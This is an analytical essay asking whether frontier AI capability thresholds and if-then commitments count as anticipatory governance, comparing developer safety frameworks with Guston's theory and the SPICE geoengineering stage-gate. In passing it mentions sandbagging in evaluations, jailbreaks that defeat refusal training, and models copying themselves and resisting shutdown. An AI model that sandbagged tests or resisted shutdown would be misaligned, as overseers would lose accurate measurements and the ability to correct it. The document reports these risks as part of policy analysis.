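# Do AI capability thresholds count as anticipatory governance?

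## What are anticipatory governance and capability thresholds, and why compare them?

Anticipatory governance is a way of managing new technologies while they are still taking shape. It comes from science and technology studies (STS), the academic study of how science, technology and society shape one another, and it grew up around nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Capability thresholds come from the AI industry. Each is a described level of ability at which an AI model should have stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing these thresholds in 2023.

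Anticipatory governance and capability thresholds both involve deciding early what to do about a technology whose effects nobody has yet seen. It is less clear whether thresholds are a form of anticipatory governance, because scholars in science and technology studies (STS) require much more than planning ahead before they apply the term.

### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance became the guiding idea of a centre at Arizona State University that studied nanotechnology in society. David Guston, a political scientist at the university, describes the centre's origins in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010). In 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research that required, among other things, regular public input and attention to social concerns within the research itself. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, then asked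 for proposals for such a centre. It planned to fund one centre with about $13 million but split the money between two. Arizona State received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 and dropped two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety. The term "anticipatory governance" hardly appears before 2001, though Guston sees a likely ancestor in the "anticipatory democracy" of Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*.

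Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the term as a "broad-based capacity extended through society" that can act on many kinds of input to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". People and institutions have or lack such a capacity before any particular problem arises. On a plain reading, "extended through society" excludes a capacity held by only one ministry or firm. The last phrase points to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards.

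The capacity has three components. One is foresight, which means thinking through several plausible futures instead of forecasting one. Guston insists that anticipation is not prediction. The Arizona centre held a scenario workshop with a laboratory designing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards.

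Engagement is meant to be a two-way exchange with the public. In spring 2008 the centre organised a National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which lay people at six places across the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston took it as proof that a representative group of citizens can reach discerning judgements about an emerging technology. He also acknowledged reasonable concerns about the forum's online component and about how much such events demand of participants.

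Integration brings social questions into the laboratory, usually by putting social scientists there. One project trained ten doctoral students to work alongside scientists and engineers, and coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The students were meant to intervene as well as observe and explain, as traditional laboratory ethnographers do. Guston reports that the scientists grew more reflective about their work and changed some of their practices.

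Barben, Fisher and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008) that nobody can build these capacities separately, and the Arizona experience supported this. A citizens' forum needs scenarios to discuss, and social scientists in a laboratory need some idea of what the public values, or they have only their own values to draw on.

Most of this evidence comes from the centre's own modest account of its work. Guston wrote that the centre's role was to demonstrate the capacities, not to put them fully into operation, and asked who would ever run a citizens' forum to influence policy directly. Fifteen years later, Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, looked at attempts to apply the idea to self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration. They found one-off exercises in public participation but no entire systems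 of governance. Guston's 2014 article also takes up an objection from the opposite side, that scholars who work this closely with scientists become complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. The standard is demanding and its own advocates have seldom seen anyone meet it, so it would be unfair to hold AI developers to it as though every other industry had met it.

### Capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for example by capping the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to do a given amount of damage. A capability threshold describes what the model can do and leaves the amount of risk implicit. For example, Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set one at the point where a model could significantly help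 people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then use them.

To find out whether a model is at or near a threshold, a developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test for an ability that could cause severe harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which testers define an unwanted behaviour and then use various techniques to try to draw it out of the model. For the weapons threshold, a team might compare how far novices get in planning such a project with and without the model's help.

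An if-then commitment determines what happens next. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not ready. Safeguards are measures that limit a model's misuse, theft or unsafe behaviour. If the novices in the example do much better with the model, the developer has to protect it against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it.

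Developers publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards in a document called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic worked on the policy with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, urged the major developers to promptly make if-then commitments that would apply until regulation was complete. The paper called for these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny.

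At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. METR found thresholds in the strict sense in nine of the twelve, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, showed no framework for six other Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

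The frameworks began as voluntary documents and have since gained some legal force. Zhu notes that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, and that California requires large developers to publish theirs.

### Why the comparison is natural, and why it is contested

Capability thresholds resemble anticipatory governance. Guston places anticipatory governance between two simple responses to a new technology, "doing" and "banning", and lists options between them, including licences, liability, treaties, testing regimes and codes of conduct. A capability threshold fits that list because the developer neither stops work nor carries on regardless.

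The motives are also similar. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. This closely resembles Collingridge's problem. Karnofsky argues for if-then commitments on the grounds that people can prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether it is imminent. An STS scholar who works with scenarios could say much the same, since scenarios are meant to help people prepare for a future without assuming it will happen.

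One of three objections to the comparison concerns prediction. To write a threshold, a developer has to say in advance which abilities matter and how they would lead to harm, and critics see this as the forecasting that anticipatory governance was meant to replace. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reliably envision from present capabilities and institutions. Some thresholds describe abilities that may lie beyond that horizon.

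The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised an older version of this worry. He complained about "if and then" scenarios, in which a writer imagines a possible technology and soon treats it as a fact that demands action today. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) applies his complaint to scenarios of AI catastrophe. It is not clear that the complaint also applies to AI developers' if-then commitments, despite the similar wording. A developer who makes one takes the promised action only after a test shows that the condition has been met, although somebody still had to choose which condition to test for.

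The second objection is that developers write the rules that bind them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, say that companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner" with little justification, and that outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed one because the tests are internal. In their comparison of cyberattack thresholds, Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause, while OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits or clear decision authority. These problems don't prove that the thresholds are in the wrong place, but they make it hard for outsiders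 to tell.

Another objection is that the public is absent. Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised it in 2023 in *Science*'s *AI safety on whose terms?*, where they called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, a later European University Institute publication, asks who sets the agenda for advanced AI and treats that question as deeper than any about testing models before release. The contents of the frameworks give the objection some support. METR lists nine elements that recur across them, from security against theft to schedules for updating the policy. The list includes outside oversight but not public consultation, though individual developers may still consult the public.

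### Two literatures that seldom meet

A brief search found no work that judges frontier safety frameworks by the standards of anticipatory governance, though several studies come close. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) draw on Guston and Barben to advise AI practitioners in general, and their worked example is a chatbot for US veterans waiting to see a counsellor. Verma and Williams apply anticipatory governance to the use of AI in the nuclear sector. Bareis and colleagues come from technology assessment, a field close to STS, but they study 81 academic papers on existential risk, not the thresholds that developers have adopted.

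Zhu draws on the social sciences to describe frameworks as "regulatory science", meaning that their authority depends on people seeing that proper procedure was followed. Most of the literature instead grades the frameworks or compares their clauses.

The work that comes closest to connecting the two is *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative. It compares developers' scaling policies with responsible innovation, a framework related to anticipatory governance. It likens the policies to emergency brakes and criticizes them for leaving developers to police themselves. OpenAI's Deep Research tool drafted the text and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative, edited it, so it is better evidence that the comparison is a natural one to make than that scholars have worked it through.

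### What would count

Almost every technology policy looks ahead in some way. If that were enough to count as anticipatory governance, capability thresholds would easily qualify, but the label would be meaningless. Guston's definition, read strictly, is too narrow, because no company's document could ever be a capacity "extended through society". It makes more sense to judge the whole practice around thresholds, including any role that outside testers, regulators and members of the public have in it.

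The rest of the test comes from responsible innovation, whose four dimensions are anticipation, reflexivity (an institution's examination of its own assumptions, interests and commitments), inclusion and responsiveness. Anticipation and inclusion largely repeat foresight and engagement. Reflexivity is much of what the laboratory studies were meant to produce, so it belongs with integration. Responsiveness, the ability to change course, matches none of the three capacities, but "manage" in Guston's definition would mean little without it. The test therefore has four demands: foresight, engagement, integration and responsiveness.

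| Demand | Where it comes from | What the practice around thresholds has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Foresight; anticipation | Its authors have considered several plausible futures, including some in which harm arrives by a path no threshold covers |
| Engagement | Engagement; inclusion | People outside the industry help to decide which futures and harms matter |
| Integration | Integration; reflexivity | Social questions reach the people who build and test models, and developers examine their own assumptions and interests |
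| Responsiveness | Responsiveness | Test results and outside objections change what developers do |

Thresholds fully count as anticipatory governance only if the practice around them meets all four demands and the four inform one another, as Barben and colleagues required of the original three. A practice with only foresight and responsiveness is contingency planning, which hospitals and power companies also do. Such planning can prevent a great deal of harm without being anticipatory governance.

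## How does a capability threshold trigger a response agreed in advance?

Before an if-then commitment can take effect, a developer has to describe how an AI model could cause severe harm, identify the ability that would make this possible, design tests for that ability and decide what the results mean.

Karnofsky works through these steps in his Carnegie Endowment primer, using the example of a model that could advise a novice on making a weapon of mass destruction. He advocates the idea, which he helped develop in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt. His example is still useful because he wrote it without the commercial and legal concerns that affect a company's policy.

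### From a threat to a threshold

Developers start with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In Karnofsky's example, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He hypothesizes that a lack of expertise stops many would-be attackers, so a model that supplied that expertise to anyone would greatly increase the number who could succeed.

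The threshold describes the ability that would make the threat real. Karnofsky, who calls it a "tripwire", sets it at the point where someone with the model's advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A model that can only recite facts about pathogens falls well short of the threshold, because it concerns help with the whole process, from production to release.

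*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing thresholds. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon, and it should be described precisely enough to guide a test. The threat should carry a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve detection after early incidents, before losses grew too large. The safeguards should also be difficult to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away.

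OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI studies some abilities that don't meet these criteria as "research categories", including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It makes sense to tie a demanding response only to something measurable, but the thresholds then cover only some of the futures that a developer has reason to worry about.

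Choosing among those futures also involves values. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that companies had explained little about how they chose their thresholds. He expected judgement calls to remain even after better research, and thought the public should have a say in which possible catastrophes justify costly safeguards.

### Tests that stand in for the real ability

The most direct test of Karnofsky's threshold is an experiment that nobody could run, because every success would release a weapon. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he imagines recruiting determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise to produce and release a particular weapon. They would have basic equipment, textbooks, search engines and the AI model, but no human expert to consult. A control group would have the same resources except the model. The model would have the threshold ability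 if the people using it succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the control group.

Researchers can approximate the experiment with laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless substitute, though these studies are still slow and expensive. Another design replaces the model with a human expert, whom some participants can consult through an online chat. This design doesn't measure any particular model, but it shows which steps novices fail at and when advice helps most, and testers can turn the transcripts into automated tests. If novices failed even with a real expert to consult, an AI adviser would probably matter less than the threat model assumes.

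The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions about chemistry and biology and mark its answers. Karnofsky described simple tests of this sort as the most common kind in 2024.

A simple test can rule out an ability much more easily than it can confirm one. Testers choose questions that any competent adviser could answer, so answering them is necessary for the ability but far from sufficient. A model that does worse than a person working without AI is therefore unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the whole job, but one that does well might have the ability or might only be able to reproduce textbook knowledge.

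A low score is good evidence of a model's limits only if testers worked hard to get its best performance, because the same model might do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. METR found a commitment to do this in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared. OpenAI also considers "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. It plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. High scores can mislead too, because a model may have memorised similar tasks from its training data.

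Quick tests also become less useful as models improve. Once a model passes them, the results can no longer rule out danger, but they don't establish it either. In February, for example, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

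Karnofsky proposes preparing for this situation with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability. In effect, this shifts the burden of proof to those who think the model is safe.

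### The safety margin and the decision

Developers can also act before a model passes the hardest tests. Karnofsky recommends a "buffer", under which safeguards become due when test results suggest that the threshold is near. A buffer allows for gaps in the tests and gives the developer time to prepare. Choosing its width requires a forecast of how quickly models will improve, and a wide buffer will sometimes impose burdensome safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

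With a margin, a company can respond when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, without first establishing that it has. OpenAI did this with its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for cyberattacks. It responded by monitoring more of Astra's use inside the company, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

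People still have to interpret the test results and decide what to do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts write a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, of their decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already creating the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

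OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. In both companies, the people who make the final decision also run the business that a delay would set back.

Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic requires an external review when a risk report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. The trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto under the policy.

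### The safeguards due, and delay if they are not ready

In Karnofsky's example, once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

Protecting a model against misuse depends on protecting its weights against theft. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules. Preventing jailbreaks was an unsolved problem when Karnofsky wrote. Even if it were solved, anyone with the weights could undo the training, whether they stole the weights or the developer published them.

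The developer then has to find out whether the safeguards work. Karnofsky suggests "red teaming", in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to draw out the dangerous behaviour and approves the safeguards only if the attempt fails. The commitment therefore relies on uncertain measurements of both what the model can do and what the safeguards can stop.

Under Karnofsky's commitment, a developer that cannot provide both protections may not release the model or even store it. A developer that has finished training a model past the threshold is already storing it, so the developer would probably have to pause at the first warning signs. Without this commitment to pause, a developer could miss its own deadline for safeguards and keep developing the model.

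In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve frameworks included conditions for halting release and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since made its own promise to delay much more conditional.

### How four current frameworks compare

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, but was still applying it to Astra in September.

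Google DeepMind (2025) described the third version of its framework in September 2025. It later added a note on version 3.1, which introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026. The table takes Google DeepMind's risk areas and threshold from METR's December 2025 account, which covers version 3.0. Meta's column follows the same account, and Meta may have changed its framework since.

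| | Anthropic (3.4) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.0, updated to 3.1) | Meta (as of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
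| Example threshold | Model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | "High": model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Model gives people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Frontier AI would uniquely enable small groups with low or moderate skills to succeed at complex chemical and biological work |
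| Safeguards due | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, jailbreak testing and security, at least as strong as those now in place | Strong security during development; strong protection against misuse before release | Security measures and limits on misuse | Measures to reduce the risk |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company | The company |
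| Is delay promised? | Only in two scenarios, both involving models past the automated-research threshold | Yes: release waits at "High", and development halts at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Yes, under stated conditions, for release and development | Yes, under stated conditions, for release and development |

All four developers have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Only Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

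The weapons thresholds sound alike but use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from approving a series of models on the grounds that each adds only a little to the one before. Meta's threshold depends on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the result could depend on what other help an attacker could find.

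Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a much larger acceleration, sustained for several months, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

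If its threshold is crossed, OpenAI plans to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic's threshold is probably easier to reach, and crossing it triggers a milder response.

Neither company has worked out exactly what safeguards the most advanced models will need. OpenAI had not specified any for the Critical level when it published the framework. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about future tests or safeguards. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control.

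Similarly, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This approach lets developers use what they learn, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether an argument is strong than whether a company has installed a particular control. Anthropic acknowledges that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

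The largest difference concerns delay. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic now promises to delay in two scenarios, both involving a model past its automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

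Anthropic has not promised to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind. It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. The change may matter little for weapons advice, because Anthropic already has safeguards and promises to maintain or improve them. It matters more for abilities that don't yet have safeguards, where a promise to delay is most useful.

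### What Karnofsky expects the commitments to achieve

Karnofsky hopes that people who disagree about timing can still prepare together, which depends on each side having its own reason to agree. People who expect the dangerous ability soon can support the commitment because they expect it to bring strong safeguards soon, while those who expect the ability much later, or never, can support it because they expect it to require little beyond some testing.

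The parties still have to agree that the ability would be dangerous and that the safeguards would be worthwhile. Karnofsky accepts that whether any commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk, and for his example he assumes a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Agreement is also easiest while the threshold is far away, because the sceptics' share of the burden grows as models approach it.

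A threshold also gives people who design tests a clear goal. A general search for dangerous abilities has no obvious end, but with a threshold, testers only have to find out whether the model is close to it. They can build a few expensive tests that answer this question well and cheaper ones that approximate them. Karnofsky hopes that companies will learn through practice which tests and safeguards work, and that regulators can later build on the results. His case is convincing for advice on weapons, where the ideal experiment is easy to describe even though nobody could run it. Anthropic has had more difficulty with its threshold for automated research, whose definition it has revised twice since February 2026 and which it writes "has proven difficult to operationalize".

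The commitments should also help companies plan. If a developer expects its models to reach a threshold in two years, it knows when its defences against jailbreaks and theft must be ready and can hire people in time. The evidence for this comes from the companies themselves. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of safeguards on time.

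Anthropic still regards this pressure as a success of its earlier policies, and now tries to create it by publishing a roadmap of safety goals. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", though it promises to grade its own progress. In April 2026, Anthropic reported meeting two of the goals, including launching its planned security research projects.

Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top". If companies can develop powerful models only with strong safeguards, they will compete partly by building good safeguards. This requires that competitors face the same requirement, and Anthropic said it made its promise to delay conditional because it had no assurance that they would.

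## What does responsible innovation ask of a decision gate?

An if-then commitment sets up a decision gate, a point that a project may not pass until someone has checked it against conditions written beforehand. Companies have long used "stage-gates" when developing products, usually to decide whether a product is feasible, saleable and safe enough to keep funding. But in 2010, British research funders used one to hold back money for a small outdoor experiment until the scientists had considered where their research might lead and what other people thought of it.

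The experiment was part of SPICE, a project on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, drew on it to work out the four dimensions of responsible innovation. They designed the framework for the UK research councils, which are public funding bodies, and the scientists they support, but argued that it applies more widely.

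### The four dimensions

Anticipation, which is close to Guston's foresight, means asking "what if" questions about the intended and unintended effects of research. For this, Stilgoe and colleagues recommend scenarios, horizon scanning and technology assessment.

Reflexive institutions examine their own assumptions and recognise that other people may see the problem differently. Codes of conduct can encourage this, as can social scientists and ethicists working inside laboratories. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) later extended reflexivity to the choice of problem. People sometimes define a problem to suit a solution they already have, and a technical fix can then crowd out social ones.

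Inclusion means that researchers discuss their work with interested groups and the wider public, through citizens' juries, focus groups or lay members on expert committees. The framework treats responsiveness separately because an institution could hold an excellent citizens' jury and then carry on as before. Stage-gates are one recommended way to be responsive, along with moratoriums, standards and open publication of results.

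Stilgoe and colleagues also sort questions about new technologies into three groups, based on concerns voiced in earlier British public dialogues. Questions about products concern the risks, the benefits and who will bear or enjoy them. Questions about processes concern how standards are set, who is in control and who takes responsibility if something goes wrong. Questions about purposes concern why researchers are doing the work, who gains from it and what the alternatives are. Regulators usually concentrate on products, especially their risks. A companion chapter, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, including Guston, 2013), also calls for examining purposes as well as products.

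### The SPICE balloon test

The £1.6 million SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) investigated whether particles released high in the atmosphere could imitate the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. Most of the work was at desks and in laboratories, but the researchers also planned an outdoor test. They would pump about 150 litres of water, or two bathfuls, up a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre above a deserted field. They wanted to learn how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, which would help them design a system twenty times as tall.

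*Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (Owen, 2014) reports that the universities' ethics procedures approved the test with little comment. The funders knew how sensitive the subject was, so they were more cautious and made funding for the test conditional on passing a stage-gate. In late 2010, funders, SPICE scientists and social scientists met to choose the gate's criteria but struggled to agree. Owen then drafted criteria with the lead funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

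An outside panel applied the criteria in June 2011. It consisted of two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer who knew about high-altitude balloons, and an adviser to an environmental group. For each criterion, the panel could recommend a pass, a pass subject to further information, or a fail. The research councils would make the final decision.

| What the SPICE team had to show | Dimensions, according to Owen | The panel's finding |
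|---|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Reflexivity | Pass |
| The test complies with regulations | Reflexivity | Pass |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on how to do so | Reflexivity, inclusion | More work needed |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as information emerges | Anticipation, reflexivity | More work needed |
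| The team has ways of finding out what the public and interested groups think of those uses and effects | Inclusion, reflexivity | More work needed, mainly with interested groups |

None of the criteria is labelled "responsiveness", presumably because the gate itself was the means of responding. The panel wanted the team to think harder about the routes by which a balloon test might lead to use of the technology, and about the social and ethical consequences of each. It worried little about water from the test falling on an empty field.

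The panel was independent of the SPICE team, but two of the framework's three authors helped to run the case. Macnaghten chaired the panel, and Owen, who had drafted the criteria, observed. They later used SPICE to explain the framework. It illustrates the framework's requirements well, but it is not an independent test of whether the framework works.

### What the public made of it

The panel also had a report on public views. Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, describe workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, each lasting a day and a half. Recruiters told participants only that they would discuss responses to climate change, to avoid attracting people with an interest in geoengineering. On the first day, participants learned about four kinds of geoengineering. For homework,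 they described what they had learned to a friend or relative. They then returned to write their own questions about the balloon test and put them to a SPICE engineer.

Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it. Very few were comfortable with the technology the test might lead to. They saw it as unnatural and as a stopgap that didn't address the causes of climate change, and some doubted that countries would ever agree on how to use it. One participant asked why anyone would test a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked. Participants wanted funders to give governance and ethics as much weight as science. Several also said, unprompted, that they were suspicious of commercial interests, months before the project ran into trouble over a patent.

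The panel accepted the workshops as meeting the public half of its last criterion. It also used them to decide what else to ask for, including a communication plan for people living near the site and a continuing review of the project's risks and ethics. This gave the exercise more influence than many public consultations have. But it involved 32 people in one country, answering a question the funders had framed. Its method also deliberately left out campaigners, whom the SPICE team was supposed to consult later. Pidgeon and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

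More than fifty campaigning organisations signed a letter demanding that the government cancel the project, which they regarded as a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. By contrast, a cross-section of the public, when consulted, had reluctantly accepted the balloon. The criteria required the team to understand such views but gave no rule for weighing them against each other.

### Why the test never took place

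The research councils postponed the test on 26 September 2011, a few weeks before it was due, to give the team time for the extra work. The campaigners' letter arrived the same day. While the team was working on the outstanding criteria, its leader, Matt Watson, learned of a patent application for the delivery system. One applicant had been a mentor at the workshop where the project began, and two others were SPICE scientists. They had applied before anyone proposed SPICE, and an EPSRC review found no breach of its rules on conflicts of interest. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled more regulation needed*, the funding bodies had known about the application before they awarded the grant.

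In May 2012 the team called off the test. Watson gave three reasons in his blog post *Testbed news* (The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2012). No international agreements governed such research, the patent application created a potential conflict of interest, and the necessary discussions would take so long that the results would no longer be very useful to the project. Watson personally thought the test premature, though many colleagues disagreed. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, Hugh Hunt, a SPICE engineer named on the patent application, blamed the funder's slowness and said the team had "had enough of waiting".

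The gate never produced a "no". The panel did not fail the project on any criterion, and the funders only postponed the experiment. But the team could not spend the money without the funders' approval, and waiting made the experiment less worthwhile. The gate also gave the scientists reason to discuss motives and ownership, which is how Watson learned of the patent. It is hard to say how much the delay and the patent each contributed to the decision not to launch. Pidgeon and colleagues name the patent as the main cause, while Peter Cox, a climate scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, thought the uncleared gate was reason enough to postpone. The rest of SPICE continued.

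Whether this was a good outcome depends partly on what one thinks the test would have led to. Hunt argued that geoengineering is cheap enough for some country to try eventually, and that it would be better to do careful research beforehand than to manage a crisis afterwards. On this view, the gate delayed useful knowledge by holding up an experiment that could hardly have hurt anyone. Owen objects that the review came too late. The research councils ruled at the start that the panel could not discuss whether SPICE should have received funding. Owen believes the process would have been more legitimate if the councils had asked the same questions in 2009 and 2010, when they were deciding what geoengineering research to fund.

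### The SPICE gate and a capability threshold

| | SPICE gate | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A planned step, from computers and laboratories to the open air | Evidence that a model has a listed ability or may be close to it |
| Who wrote the criteria? | Owen and the lead funder, after a meeting that included the scientists | The developer |
| Who judges? | An outside panel advised and the research councils decided | Company staff advise and company leaders decide, with some outside review |
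| Can reviewers question purposes? | In part: the panel could examine future uses, but not the decision to fund the project | The threshold concerns dangerous abilities and safeguards, not the reasons for building the model |
| Is "no" a possible outcome? | Yes: the panel could recommend a fail and the councils could withhold the money | Yes in most frameworks, but the developer has to refuse itself |

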